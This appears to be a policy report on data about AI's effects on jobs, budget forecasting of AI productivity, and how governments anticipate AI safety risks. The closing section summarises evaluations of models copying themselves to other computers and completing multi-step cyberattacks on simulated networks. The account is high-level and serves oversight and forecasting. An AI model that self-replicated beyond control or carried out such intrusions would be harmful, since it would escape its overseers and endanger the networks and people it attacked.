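Payroll records show what firms did, regardless of what their managers believe. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that employers file quarterly wage records with state agencies to run unemployment insurance, and the states pass them to the Census Bureau. The records cover millions of workers, but they reach the public about nine months late and generally omit occupation, so a researcher can't tell whether a bank that shrank lost programmers or receptionists. Washington state has begun to require occupation codes. Goldschlag suggests also taking occupations from tax returns and adding the National Directory of New Hires, since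 employers must report each new hire within 20 days.

Private payroll companies such as ADP already have timely records by occupation. But their clients are not a random sample of employers, and a payroll company can stop sharing its data at any time.

Job adverts change even earlier, because an employer who plans to shrink a department usually stops advertising before anyone leaves. The data company Lightcast collects adverts, and Revelio collects career profiles. But one advert may fill ten posts or none, and employers fill many jobs without advertising. So adverts are a better guide to changes in what employers want than to how many people they hire.

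Layoff notices can show job losses before they happen, because U.S. federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. But the notices leave out smaller firms and firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, which is how AI might reduce entry-level jobs. Employers also don't have to say whether AI caused the layoffs.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consultancy that tallies announced job cuts, records the reasons employers give. The Western Journal's *It's Not All Doom and Gloom* (2026) reports that the consultancy counted 116,175 cuts attributed to AI from January to August 2026, roughly 22% of all announced cuts. That is about 14,500 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors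 would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. Announced cuts may not happen, and the count misses jobs that AI creates, which The Economist, cited in the same article, estimates at roughly 1 million since mid-2023.

Figures on unemployment benefit claims come out every week, faster than almost any other official data. But most people who were unemployed in 2022 did not apply for benefits, according to BLS figures cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, and claims do not record whether AI contributed to the job loss.

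AI companies hold the most direct evidence of what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in 2025, sorts conversations by work task and by whether the user hands the task to Claude or works through it with Claude. In the first edition, software development and writing made up about half of all usage, and 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies. An AI company could in principle release such figures within days and break them down by individual task, which no government survey can do.

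But usage data describe only one company's customers. If programmers moved from Claude to a rival, coding would shrink in Anthropic's figures even if programmers used AI as much as before. Conversations also don't show whether the user's employer sold more or hired fewer people as a result. Records of AI payments have a similar weakness. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, reported that 48% of businesses in its data paid for AI in February 2026, when the Census figure was 18%.

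### The dispute over young workers

In 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported what looked like an early effect of AI on jobs in ADP's payroll records. In their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they rated each occupation's exposure to AI, then compared the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in more and less exposed occupations, controlling for other changes at each firm.

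Suppose a bank employs 100 young programmers and 100 young maintenance workers. If it cuts both groups to 90 in a bad year, the method shows no AI effect. If the programmers fall to 84 while the maintenance workers stay at 100, the method shows a 16% relative decline, as the study found. An August 2026 update put the gap at 19%.

A relative gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs can appear even if no jobs are lost. The gap is 19% if exposed jobs fall from 100 to 81 while the others hold steady, but also if exposed jobs stay at 100 while the others grow to 123. Unemployment insurance would cost more only in the first case. The Stanford economists titled their update "No Widespread Displacement", then went on to discuss the gap for young workers.

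Critics agree that young workers are struggling but dispute the cause. Two other teams, one using Lightcast's job adverts and the other using unemployment claims and Revelio's career profiles, found that AI-exposed jobs began to decline before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the decline. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, which hit technology firms hard. AI could still have deepened the decline later, so the timing weakens the Stanford result but does not disprove it.

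Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a more specific alternative explanation for falls in early-career hiring. In both Revelio and Lightcast data, they found that firms' work-from-home policies predicted these falls more robustly than AI adoption did. This is plausible because new recruits learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so employers whose staff work from home have less reason to hire people who need training.

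The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because most jobs that people can do from home are screen jobs, which AI can also affect. Jobs where only one of the two applies are more informative. A hotel receptionist's work, for example, is exposed to AI but has to be done on site. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that their pattern held when they dropped occupations suited to remote work. This answers the simplest version of the objection that remote work explains the pattern, but it does not refute Lambert and Schindler, who compare firms' policies and look at hiring.

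Wu found no effect from AI on recent graduates. This result is compatible with the Stanford gap, because graduates who fail to find programming work may take jobs in sales. They then count as employed graduates but do not appear among the young programmers in the payroll records. Ozimek and Goldschlag found recent weakness among young workers both with and without degrees, which fits poorly with AI as the main cause, since graduates do more of the exposed work. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms advertising for people to integrate generative AI cut their junior hiring, though such firms may have been reorganising anyway.

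Small samples also make early effects hard to detect. If a survey finds 100 young programmers one year and 81 some years later, even a true 19% fall would be hard to tell from noise, because two random samples of that size typically differ by about 13 people through chance alone. Studies based on the Current Population Survey disagree: some find little difference in employment between workers more and less exposed to AI, while others find lower employment and shorter hours among the exposed.

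The gap in the payroll data is probably real, but the evidence so far does not show how much of it AI caused. If remote work is responsible, the gap should level off once working habits settle, whereas if AI is responsible, it should widen and spread to older workers and other occupations as adoption grows. The rise from 16% to 19% slightly supports the AI explanation, though slow adjustment to remote work could also have caused it.

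### The AI Workforce Hub

The US government plans to address the lack of data through the Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the department is to lead a sustained effort to evaluate AI's effect on the labour market, with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The hub is also meant to publish recurring analyses and build scenarios for "a range of potential AI impact levels". Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, wants it to become the "central source of truth" on AI and work, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

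Private data are central to the design of the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*. Its page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the jobs sites LinkedIn and Indeed, Lightcast, Ramp and Walmart. Neither Anthropic nor ADP is on the list, although the Economic Index depends on Anthropic's data and the Stanford study depends on ADP's.

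The hub does not appear to have opened or published any analysis by the end of November 2026. In April Stockton promised a launch in "the coming months", but in July the hub had still not launched, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China’s teachings*. In August Keith Sonderling, then acting labour secretary, told Axios that the department had signed agreements with many technology companies and would make the findings public. When the Senate confirmed him later in the year, The New Republic's *Just How Bad Will Trump’s New Labor Secretary Be?* reported that little seemed to have come of the department's request that BLS examine data on AI and work.

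Officials have also described its purpose differently. The department's page calls it a research and development laboratory, but in GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*, Sonderling described it as a central source of guidance on AI literacy and the law on using AI in hiring. A guidance library would help employers, but it would not help anyone forecast job losses.

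GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wants the hub to help policymakers prepare for disruption and to keep shortages of skilled workers from slowing AI adoption. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, published by GovAI and the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a four-part approach. The first two parts would combine data on AI use with data on employment, wages and hiring, store it securely within the hub, and give researchers access. The third would add AI questions to federal surveys, including the Current Population Survey. In the fourth, a voluntary committee of leading economists would analyse the combined data and regularly forecast AI's effects on the workforce.

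The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) plans to include questions about AI in its American Time Use Survey for two years, starting in January 2027. Respondents to the survey account for a full day's activities. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the new questions will cover whether people have used AI, for which tasks, and how its use relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. As of July 2026, the White House budget office had not yet approved them. BLS normally publishes each year's results the following summer, so the first would probably appear in mid-2028. They could show time savings that GDP misses, but not whether employers are hiring fewer people.

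The U.S. Congress' *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) would write the hub into law. Senators introduced it in December 2025, and Congress had not passed it by February 2026. The bill would also require AI questions in five federal surveys within a year, and statistics on AI use at least every six months, based on data that companies share voluntarily. Employers announcing a mass layoff would have to state whether AI was a substantial factor, estimate the percentage of the job losses it caused, and list any retraining they had offered.

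The bill also asks the Labor Department or another body to publish forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range, normally from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the outcome should fall inside it 60% of the time. Officials would later have to score the forecasts and compare them with a simple benchmark, such as a continued trend. The forecasts would leave out recessions, wars and pandemics. That is sensible in principle, but after a recession somebody would have to decide how much of a fall in paralegal jobs to attribute to AI, and the young-worker dispute shows how hard that is.

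### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

"The government does not have the data," Sonderling told Axios, and the hub asks companies that do. But an AI company chooses which usage data to share, and it has an interest in what the data show, because evidence of large productivity gains helps it sell its models and evidence of lay-offs may invite regulation.

The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that firms with sensitive effects on their workforce may decline to take part. Their absence could cause a large bias. For example, if AI led 20 of 100 equally sized employers to cut junior hiring by 30% and the other 80 cut nothing, the true average cut would be 6%. If 40 of the unaffected employers but only two of the affected ones shared their data, the average cut in the shared data would be 1.4%. Adding more volunteers would not reduce the bias unless more of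 the affected employers took part.

Compulsory reporting would deal with that problem. In the U.S., the bipartisan *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* would require covered employers to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining substantially due to AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results every quarter. By contrast, Congress's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* relies on voluntary disclosure.

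Opponents can point to the cost of collecting the information and the risk to trade secrets and employees' privacy. A more serious problem is that employers often don't know which changes AI caused. A firm that introduces AI, merges two departments and loses a big customer in the same quarter can only guess how many lay-offs to attribute to AI, and a legal duty to report the guess would not make it accurate. Many firms would guess low if they expected the reports to lead to enforcement. The PREPARE Act addresses this fear for voluntary data by limiting them to statistical use and barring their use in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases.

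The case for requiring employers to report is stronger for facts they already know, such as each worker's occupation and the firm's spending on AI, than for the reasons their headcount changed. Statistical agencies could link those records to hiring and departures, as Goldschlag proposes, and compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. Researchers would still disagree about the role of remote work, but they would have data on most employers instead of one payroll company's clients.

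## How should official budget forecasts allow for AI?

Budget offices cannot wait for better data on employers before accounting for AI, because every budget forecast already includes an estimate of productivity growth. A forecaster who leaves AI out is assuming that it will add nothing to that growth. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in annual productivity growth, compounded until 2031, can determine whether a government meets its own fiscal rules.

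### What the forecasters assume

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper published with the November 2025 Budget, explains the OBR's reasoning, which draws on published studies and its own analysis. In the OBR's alternative scenarios, AI adds less than 0.1 points or as much as 0.8. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR expects most of the effect in the second half of the decade.

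In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, the OBR kept its central estimate of AI's contribution at 0.2 points by the medium term, despite a year of rapid AI progress. It also kept its forecast that TFP growth will reach 0.8% a year in 2030.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is more cautious and assumes about 0.1 points a year. In its current outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, while an ageing population holds back the supply of labour. That forecast reflects economic developments only up to 3 December 2025.

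The Australian Treasury has used a much higher figure. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026), an Australian Associated Press story, describes a brief to the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, that put AI's productivity gains at 1.2% a year by 2030. The Treasury stressed in the brief that the estimate was very uncertain and that the benefits could take decades to appear. The story does not give the Treasury's method or specify the kind of productivity. In its 2023 Intergenerational Report, the Treasury assumed that productivity would grow by 1.2% a year from all sources combined, so the brief's estimate, taken literally, implies that AI would double the growth rate.

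That would be hard to achieve by 2030. Reserve Bank of Australia data from late 2025 suggested that one business in ten used AI in a significant way. If those businesses produced a tenth of national output, they would have to become 12% more productive every year, on average, to raise national productivity by 1.2% a year. If businesses producing 40% of output used AI that heavily, 3% a year would be enough. The 1.2% also comes from advice to a minister, which does not have to be reliable enough to base a budget on.

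The table converts each annual figure into a gain over ten years.

| Forecaster | Extra productivity growth a year | Extra productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | about 0.1 points | 1% |
| OBR, lower case | under 0.1 points | under 1% |
| OBR, central | 0.2 points | 2% |
| OBR, upper case | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Australian Treasury brief | 1.2 points by 2030 | 13%, if that rate lasted ten years |

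Differences in definition explain little of this spread. A rise in total factor productivity (TFP) makes investment more profitable, so output per hour eventually rises by more than TFP does. In the OBR's long-run projections, 1% growth in TFP corresponds to 1.5% growth in output per hour. Even if CBO's 0.1 points refers to TFP, that would be only about 0.15 points on the OBR's measure. Both offices' estimates are well below the OECD economists' range for the two countries, which starts at 0.4 points.

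### Reasons to keep the baseline low

The OBR has long overestimated productivity growth. Over ten years it lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2% to 1¼% because growth kept falling short, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*. It has since cut the figure again, to 1.1% in 2031, and AI accounts for nearly a fifth of that. Some outside forecasters have been more pessimistic. *Narrow street*, written by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, before the OBR's latest cut, forecast total factor productivity growth of 0.4% by 2030.

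If growth falls short of the forecast, the government must borrow or raise taxes to pay for spending it has already promised, whereas growth above the forecast leaves it with money to spare.

Recent data give the OBR little reason to raise its figure. The OBR would expect AI to speed up productivity growth first in the industries that produce it and later in those that adopt it. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6% between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6% in the years before the pandemic. In professional and scientific services it grew by 3.7%, compared with 1.1%. But growth also rose in hotels and restaurants, from 1.1% to 3.2%, and few people credit AI with that. In finance, where the OECD economists think nearly half of the work is exposed to AI, growth slowed from 2.5% to 0.3%. These figures are volatile and cover less than two years,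 so the OBR is right not to draw strong conclusions from them.

### Caution is also a forecast

A low forecast of AI's productivity gains can still be wrong, and it makes the public finances look weaker. In 2025, *Trend setters*, by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, estimated that cutting annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points would worsen the public finances by £14 billion in 2029-30. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that the government would meet its main fiscal rule that year with £15 billion to spare. If the OBR had assumed from the start of its forecast that AI would add 0.4 points, the bottom of the OECD range, that margin would have roughly doubled. If it had assumed no gain from AI, much of the margin might have disappeared, though probably less than £14 billion, because the OBR expects AI's gains to arrive late.

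The OBR describes its central forecast as the middle of the range of possible outcomes, with better and worse results about equally likely. This works well when the range is symmetrical, but for AI the upper case is 0.6 points above the centre, while the lower case is at most 0.2 points below it. If the chances were 30% for 0.05 points, 50% for 0.2 and 20% for 0.8, the middle outcome would be 0.2 but the average would be about 0.28. An office that always reports the middle outcome will usually be close but occasionally far too low. A government deciding how much to borrow should consider the average and the costs of the highest and lowest outcomes.

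Some of the evidence for caution has also changed. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published new estimates of hours worked that take fuller account of holidays. Its estimate of growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. This 0.6-point revision is three times the effect the OBR expects from AI. The OBR concedes that its old forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years. But tax revenue depends more on output per worker, and the ONS raised its growth estimate for that measure by only 0.1 points, so the budget case for caution is mostly unchanged.

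The OBR should justify the 0.2 figure as it would any other forecast and make clear what would change it, though none of this shows that the figure is too low. It promises to keep watching the evidence, but it has not said what adoption rate, or growth in which industries, would lead it to revise the figure.

### When income moves from wages to profits

A budget office also has to forecast who receives the extra income, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. In a box on AI, the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), published in July, works through a scenario in which wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76. Total GDP is the same as in the baseline. The OBR puts the average effective tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits. When 20% of GDP moves from one to the other, the loss is:

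0.20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 0.038

Tax revenue therefore falls by nearly 4% of GDP, from about 38% to under 35%.

The OBR calls the scenario, in which the wage share halves, highly stylised and places it near the upper end of published estimates. Labour's share of income in the UK has been roughly stable since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace the work of about 10% of the labour force and support the work of a further 30%. That estimate fits a gradual shift better than a halving of the wage share. The scenario is still useful because it implies that each 1% of GDP that moves from wages to profits reduces tax revenue by about 0.19% of GDP, or some £6 billion a year at today's prices.

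Faster growth could cover much of the loss. If the tax share fell by a tenth, GDP would have to be 11% larger than otherwise by 2075-76 to raise the same revenue. That takes about 0.23 points of extra growth a year over 45 years, close to the OBR's central estimate for AI. That revenue would buy less if public-sector pay and pensions had risen with the larger economy, but they tend to follow average earnings, which lag far behind GDP in this scenario. The OBR's box covers only taxes, so it leaves out this potentially large saving on spending.

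It is less certain that the profits would be taxed at all. Companies can book them abroad, and AI income may take forms that existing taxes do not cover. The OBR notes proposals to tax consumption, wealth or AI use more heavily instead.

Public spending could also fall for reasons unrelated to wages. The OBR projects that health spending will rise from 8% to 13% of GDP by 2075-76, partly because productivity grows more slowly in hospitals than elsewhere. Without those extra cost pressures, it would reach only about 9%. The OBR suggests this might happen through new technology or through governments holding costs down for decades. If AI made the health service as productive as the rest of the economy, it would therefore save about as much as the government would lose if the wage share halved.

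### Workers who lose their jobs

Neither budget office expects AI to push up unemployment. CBO forecasts that the American rate will fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032, and the OBR forecasts that the British rate will fall from 5.1% in 2027 to 4.1% in 2031. Both forecasts include some extra productivity from AI, so they imply that displaced workers will find other jobs quickly enough to have no lasting effect on the national rate.

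In March 2026 the OBR estimated that if unemployment peaked at around 7%, borrowing would be about £20 billion a year higher on average, more than the £15 billion margin against the fiscal rule. The cost could be smaller if AI caused the rise in unemployment, because companies would still be producing the output and paying tax on the profits. But it could also last longer, because employers rehire after an ordinary recession, whereas a bank that has automated its claims department has no reason to. The state may then have to pay for retraining and years of benefits.

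### Growth, interest rates and debt

Faster growth makes a given debt easier to carry, but it tends to come with higher interest rates. The change in the ratio of debt to GDP from one year to the next follows a short equation:

d₁ = d₀ × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − p

Here d₀ and d₁ are this year's and next year's debt as shares of GDP, r is the average interest rate the government pays, and g is the growth rate of GDP in cash terms. The primary surplus, p, is tax revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. If r is higher than g, the debt ratio rises unless the government runs a primary surplus.

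A hypothetical country has debt of 100% of GDP, growth of 3.5%, an interest rate of 4% and a primary surplus of zero. In this example, AI raises growth by 0.5 percentage points and the interest rate by 0.7 percentage points.

| Case | Growth | Interest rate | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 3.5% | 4.0% | 116% of GDP |
| AI raises growth only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| AI raises both | 4.0% | 4.7% | 122% |
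| AI raises both, and the government runs a primary surplus of 0.5% of GDP | 4.0% | 4.7% | 106% |
| AI raises interest rates but growth only abroad | 3.5% | 4.7% | 141% |

In the third case, the country is 16% richer after 30 years than it would have been without AI, but its debt ratio is higher. The last case, in which a country adopts little AI, is the worst for any government, because the country still borrows in world markets, where AI builders elsewhere are competing for the same savings. The OBR lists this among the risks to the UK.

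Rates rise because people who expect to be richer save less. In the standard model, the real interest rate depends on expected growth:

r = ρ + θ × g

Both r and g are now adjusted for inflation. The constant ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. If θ is 1.4, an extra 0.5 points of growth raises the interest rate by 0.7 points, as in the table. If θ is 0.8, the rate rises by only 0.4 points, and the debt ratio improves. Economists often use values between one and two, so the case where the interest rate rises more than growth is at least as likely.

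For the first few years the effect on the budget looks much better. The OBR estimates that 0.1 points less growth in cash GDP from 2027-28 would add £9 billion to the current budget deficit (the gap between tax revenue and day-to-day spending) in 2031-32, so 0.5 points more would cut it by about £45 billion. A rise of 0.7 points in interest rates would add only £11 billion. These figures overstate the benefit for two reasons. First, higher rates apply initially only to new borrowing and to debt whose cost follows the Bank of England's rate. A one-point rise would cost £16 billion a year by 2031-32, but about £37 billion a year once it applied to the whole debt. Second, departmental budgets are set in cash, so extra tax revenue reduces the deficit unless ministers spend it, which they often do.

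In its 50-year projections, the OBR tests a scenario with higher productivity growth, partly because AI might have a larger effect. Growth is 0.4 percentage points a year above the baseline, but the OBR keeps interest rates unchanged, which amounts to setting θ at zero and makes the scenario too optimistic about the public finances. In a separate exercise, the OBR does let interest rates respond to debt, and they are 2.2 percentage points higher if debt rises to 300% of GDP by 2075-76 than if it holds steady. An AI scenario ought to include both effects, because faster income growth would push rates up while slower growth in debt pulled them down.

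### What interest rates reveal about expectations

The same equation can be used in reverse, to infer investors' expectations from real interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish did this to examine whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that either makes growth explosive or kills everyone. People who expect either great wealth or death have less reason to save, so long-term real rates should rise in both cases. Those rates are far below what the theory would predict if investors thought such AI was close.

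Bond yields give a strong signal of faster growth only when investors are fairly sure it is coming. Suppose θ is one, growth is normally 2% a year, and investors think it might jump to 30% a year halfway through the life of a ten-year inflation-adjusted bond. If they were certain of the jump, the bond's real yield would be about 13 percentage points higher than otherwise. At a 50% chance it would be about 4.5 points higher, and at a 10% chance only about 0.7 points higher. Ten-year UK government bond yields moved between roughly 4.5% and 5.5% from March to October 2026, while energy prices and war in the Middle East were dominating the news. The effect of a 10% chance of explosive growth could go unnoticed in a range that wide.

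The theory may also get people's reactions wrong. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push rates down. Investors may also save more if they think wealth will matter more after the change. So low rates are decent evidence that investors as a group do not expect an upheaval soon, but weak evidence about whether one is coming, since investors can be wrong. Low rates are still useful to a budget office, which can treat explosive growth as a scenario to prepare for without building it into its forecast of the government's borrowing rate.

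### Why central banks find AI hard to read

Central banks set interest rates by judging how much spare capacity the economy has. They look at unemployment, wages and the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. The OBR estimates the UK's gap at 1.1% of potential output in 2026. AI could shift each of these measures independently of the business cycle.

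Suppose unemployment rises from 5% to 6%. If the lowest unemployment rate compatible with stable inflation is 4.1%, the economy has plenty of slack and a central bank would cut interest rates. But if AI has made many clerks' skills obsolete, that lowest rate may have risen to 5.5%, and lower interest rates would not reverse most of the rise in unemployment. A bank that cut interest rates by half a point for every point of slack would cut by about one point in the first case and a quarter of a point in the second. It would have to decide before anyone knew which case applied, and the dispute over young workers shows how long it can take to find out.

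Strong growth is just as ambiguous. Companies building data centres buy land, chips and electricity now, which adds to demand and inflation, while any extra output from AI comes later. The OBR faced this problem when British growth beat its forecast in 2026. It had to decide whether the economy's capacity had grown or demand had risen relative to capacity. It judged that capacity had grown, and raised its estimate of potential output.

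Some central bankers have turned to scenarios. In a speech in February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described two hypothetical futures, one in which AI mainly helps people do their present jobs better and one in which it transforms the economy. A central bank can change its interest rate every few weeks, so it can wait to see which future is emerging, as long as it knows which early signs to look for. A chancellor has less room to wait, because a Budget sets some taxes and spending for years.

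### Putting the effects in one scenario

Budget offices mostly test these effects one at a time. The CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) estimates four less favourable economic scenarios separately. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion, an increase of 0.7% to 1.6%. The OBR has published separate figures for faster productivity growth, higher unemployment, a falling wage share and higher interest rates. AI could bring all four of these changes at once, and their combined effect on the budget would differ from the effect of any one alone.

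The table uses the OBR's figures for 2031-32. For the wage share, it takes the 20-percentage-point fall over 45 years in the OBR's July scenario and assumes an even pace, which gives 2.2 points in five years.

| Effect | Change in the deficit |
|---|---|
| Growth 0.5 points a year higher | £45 billion lower |
| Interest rates 0.7 points higher | £11 billion higher |
| Wage share 2.2 points lower | £16 billion higher |
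| Unemployment peaking at about 7% | £20 billion higher (yearly average) |
| All four | about £2 billion higher |

The last line probably overstates the damage. Part of the fall in wages comes from people losing their jobs, so the table counts some of the lost tax twice. The unemployment estimate also assumes a weaker economy than this one. But even if the last two effects were half as large, they would take £18 billion off a gain of £45 billion, and higher interest rates would take another £11 billion. A treasury that looked only at the first line would think it had more than twice as much extra money to spend as it really did.

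The OBR already has a suitable method. For its energy price scenarios in October 2026, it started with the direct effect of higher oil and gas prices, then added higher interest rates, the response of wages, and finally the money departments would need to keep up with inflation, reporting the result at each stage. An AI scenario built the same way could start from the upper case of 0.8 points. The central forecast could stay at 0.2, and ministers would see how much of the possible gain they could safely spend.

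## How can governments anticipate AI's safety risks?

Budget offices can correct a forecast of AI's economic gains as data arrive, but data on AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered diseases would come only after people had been harmed. Governments therefore need earlier warning signs. Testing AI systems provides such signs for some risks and almost none for others.

### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is the easiest risk to foresee because people who want to do harm already exist. Criminals and hostile states break into computer networks, and a few people have tried to make biological weapons. Many of them lack skills that AI might supply, and testers can measure those skills in an AI system. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will "almost certainly" keep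 making intrusions more effective. British intelligence analysts reserve that phrase for a probability of about 95% or more.

Loss of control is harder to foresee because there are no past cases to count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Testers have to find out whether a system could escape control and whether it would try. Ability is simpler to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rose quickly from under 5% to over 60%. Whether a system would try is harder to test because it depends on how the system behaves outside a test.

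System-wide risks, such as dependence on a few providers, come from how widely people use AI. Suppose ten public services buy AI tools from ten suppliers, and each tool has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is effectively zero. If all ten tools run on the same underlying model, and the failures come from that model, the chance is 1%. Testing the model would not reveal this shared dependence, but a list of which model each service relies on would. Officials could then practice running the services without that model for a week.

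In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called Britain's reliance on foreign technology a matter of national security and democratic power, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* that he thinks AI's potential to create monopolies gets too little attention. His report's chapters on systemic risk cover jobs and human autonomy.

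### From a test to a warning

Officials turn a capability evaluation into a warning by starting from a harmful outcome, such as a lone criminal taking over a company's network. Specialists list the steps that lead to it. Testers measure how well AI systems do each step and how often a system completes them all, then repeat the tests on new models to find the trend. Officials also need to set a threshold in advance, so that a result that crosses it leads to action.

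Testers have to run the whole attack as well as its separate steps, because a small improvement on single steps can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% a step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. In real attacks a model can often retry a failed step, which improves its odds, but scores on single steps can still change little just before the whole attack becomes feasible.

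The trend then gives a rough date:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

If models can do tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, and officials worry about four-hour tasks, the length of tasks models can do must grow 16-fold, or double four times, to reach that threshold. That would take 32 months if the length doubles every eight months, or 16 months if it doubles every four.

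One example of a threshold is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. Acting when a risk cannot be ruled out is sensible, because firm proof often arrives after release. Several developers had already done this in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

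### The UK's cyber tests

AISI, founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It runs two kinds of cyber test. One is a set of separate tasks, which AISI uses to calculate a time horizon much as METR does for software. The other is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to attack from start to finish.

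DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release from December 2025, estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. Success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%, and a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends.

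AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Eight-hour tasks are 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings away. The dates for eight-hour tasks in the first two rows of the table are calculated from that starting point.

| Date | AISI's evidence | What a government could have concluded |
|---|---|---|
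| November 2025 | Horizon doubles every 8 months | Eight-hour tasks arrive around the end of 2028, so a three-year spending plan can cover better defences |
| February 2026 | Horizon doubles every 4.7 months | They arrive in late summer 2027, so the money has to be in the next budget |
| April 2026 | A model completes a 32-step attack | Small, weakly defended networks are already exposed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview completes every task of eight hours or more, on every attempt | The trend no longer gives a date, so plans should assume a faster pace |
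| December 2026 | Two models defeat a well-defended simulated network in every completed run | Risk assessments from 2025 need redoing |

Models took about seven months to reach a level that the November trend had placed more than three years away. The February estimate had looked robust because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI removed one model at a time from the data. But that check can only show whether a past trend depends on one model, not whether the next model will follow the trend.

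AISI also kept the February estimate internal at first, so ministers could have acted on it but companies could not. On 15 April the business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to business leaders that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. In the letter, she told them to plan for rapid increases over the next year, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She was right to warn them, and a two-month delay is short for a government, but it was nearly half a doubling time.

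The 32-step attack takes place on a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack. The table shows how many of ten attempts completed all 32 steps.

| Model | Complete attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 |
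| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. These averages were a better early warning than the counts of complete attacks, since a model that gets halfway every time still scores zero. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The change from zero successes in every earlier model to several is much harder to explain by luck.

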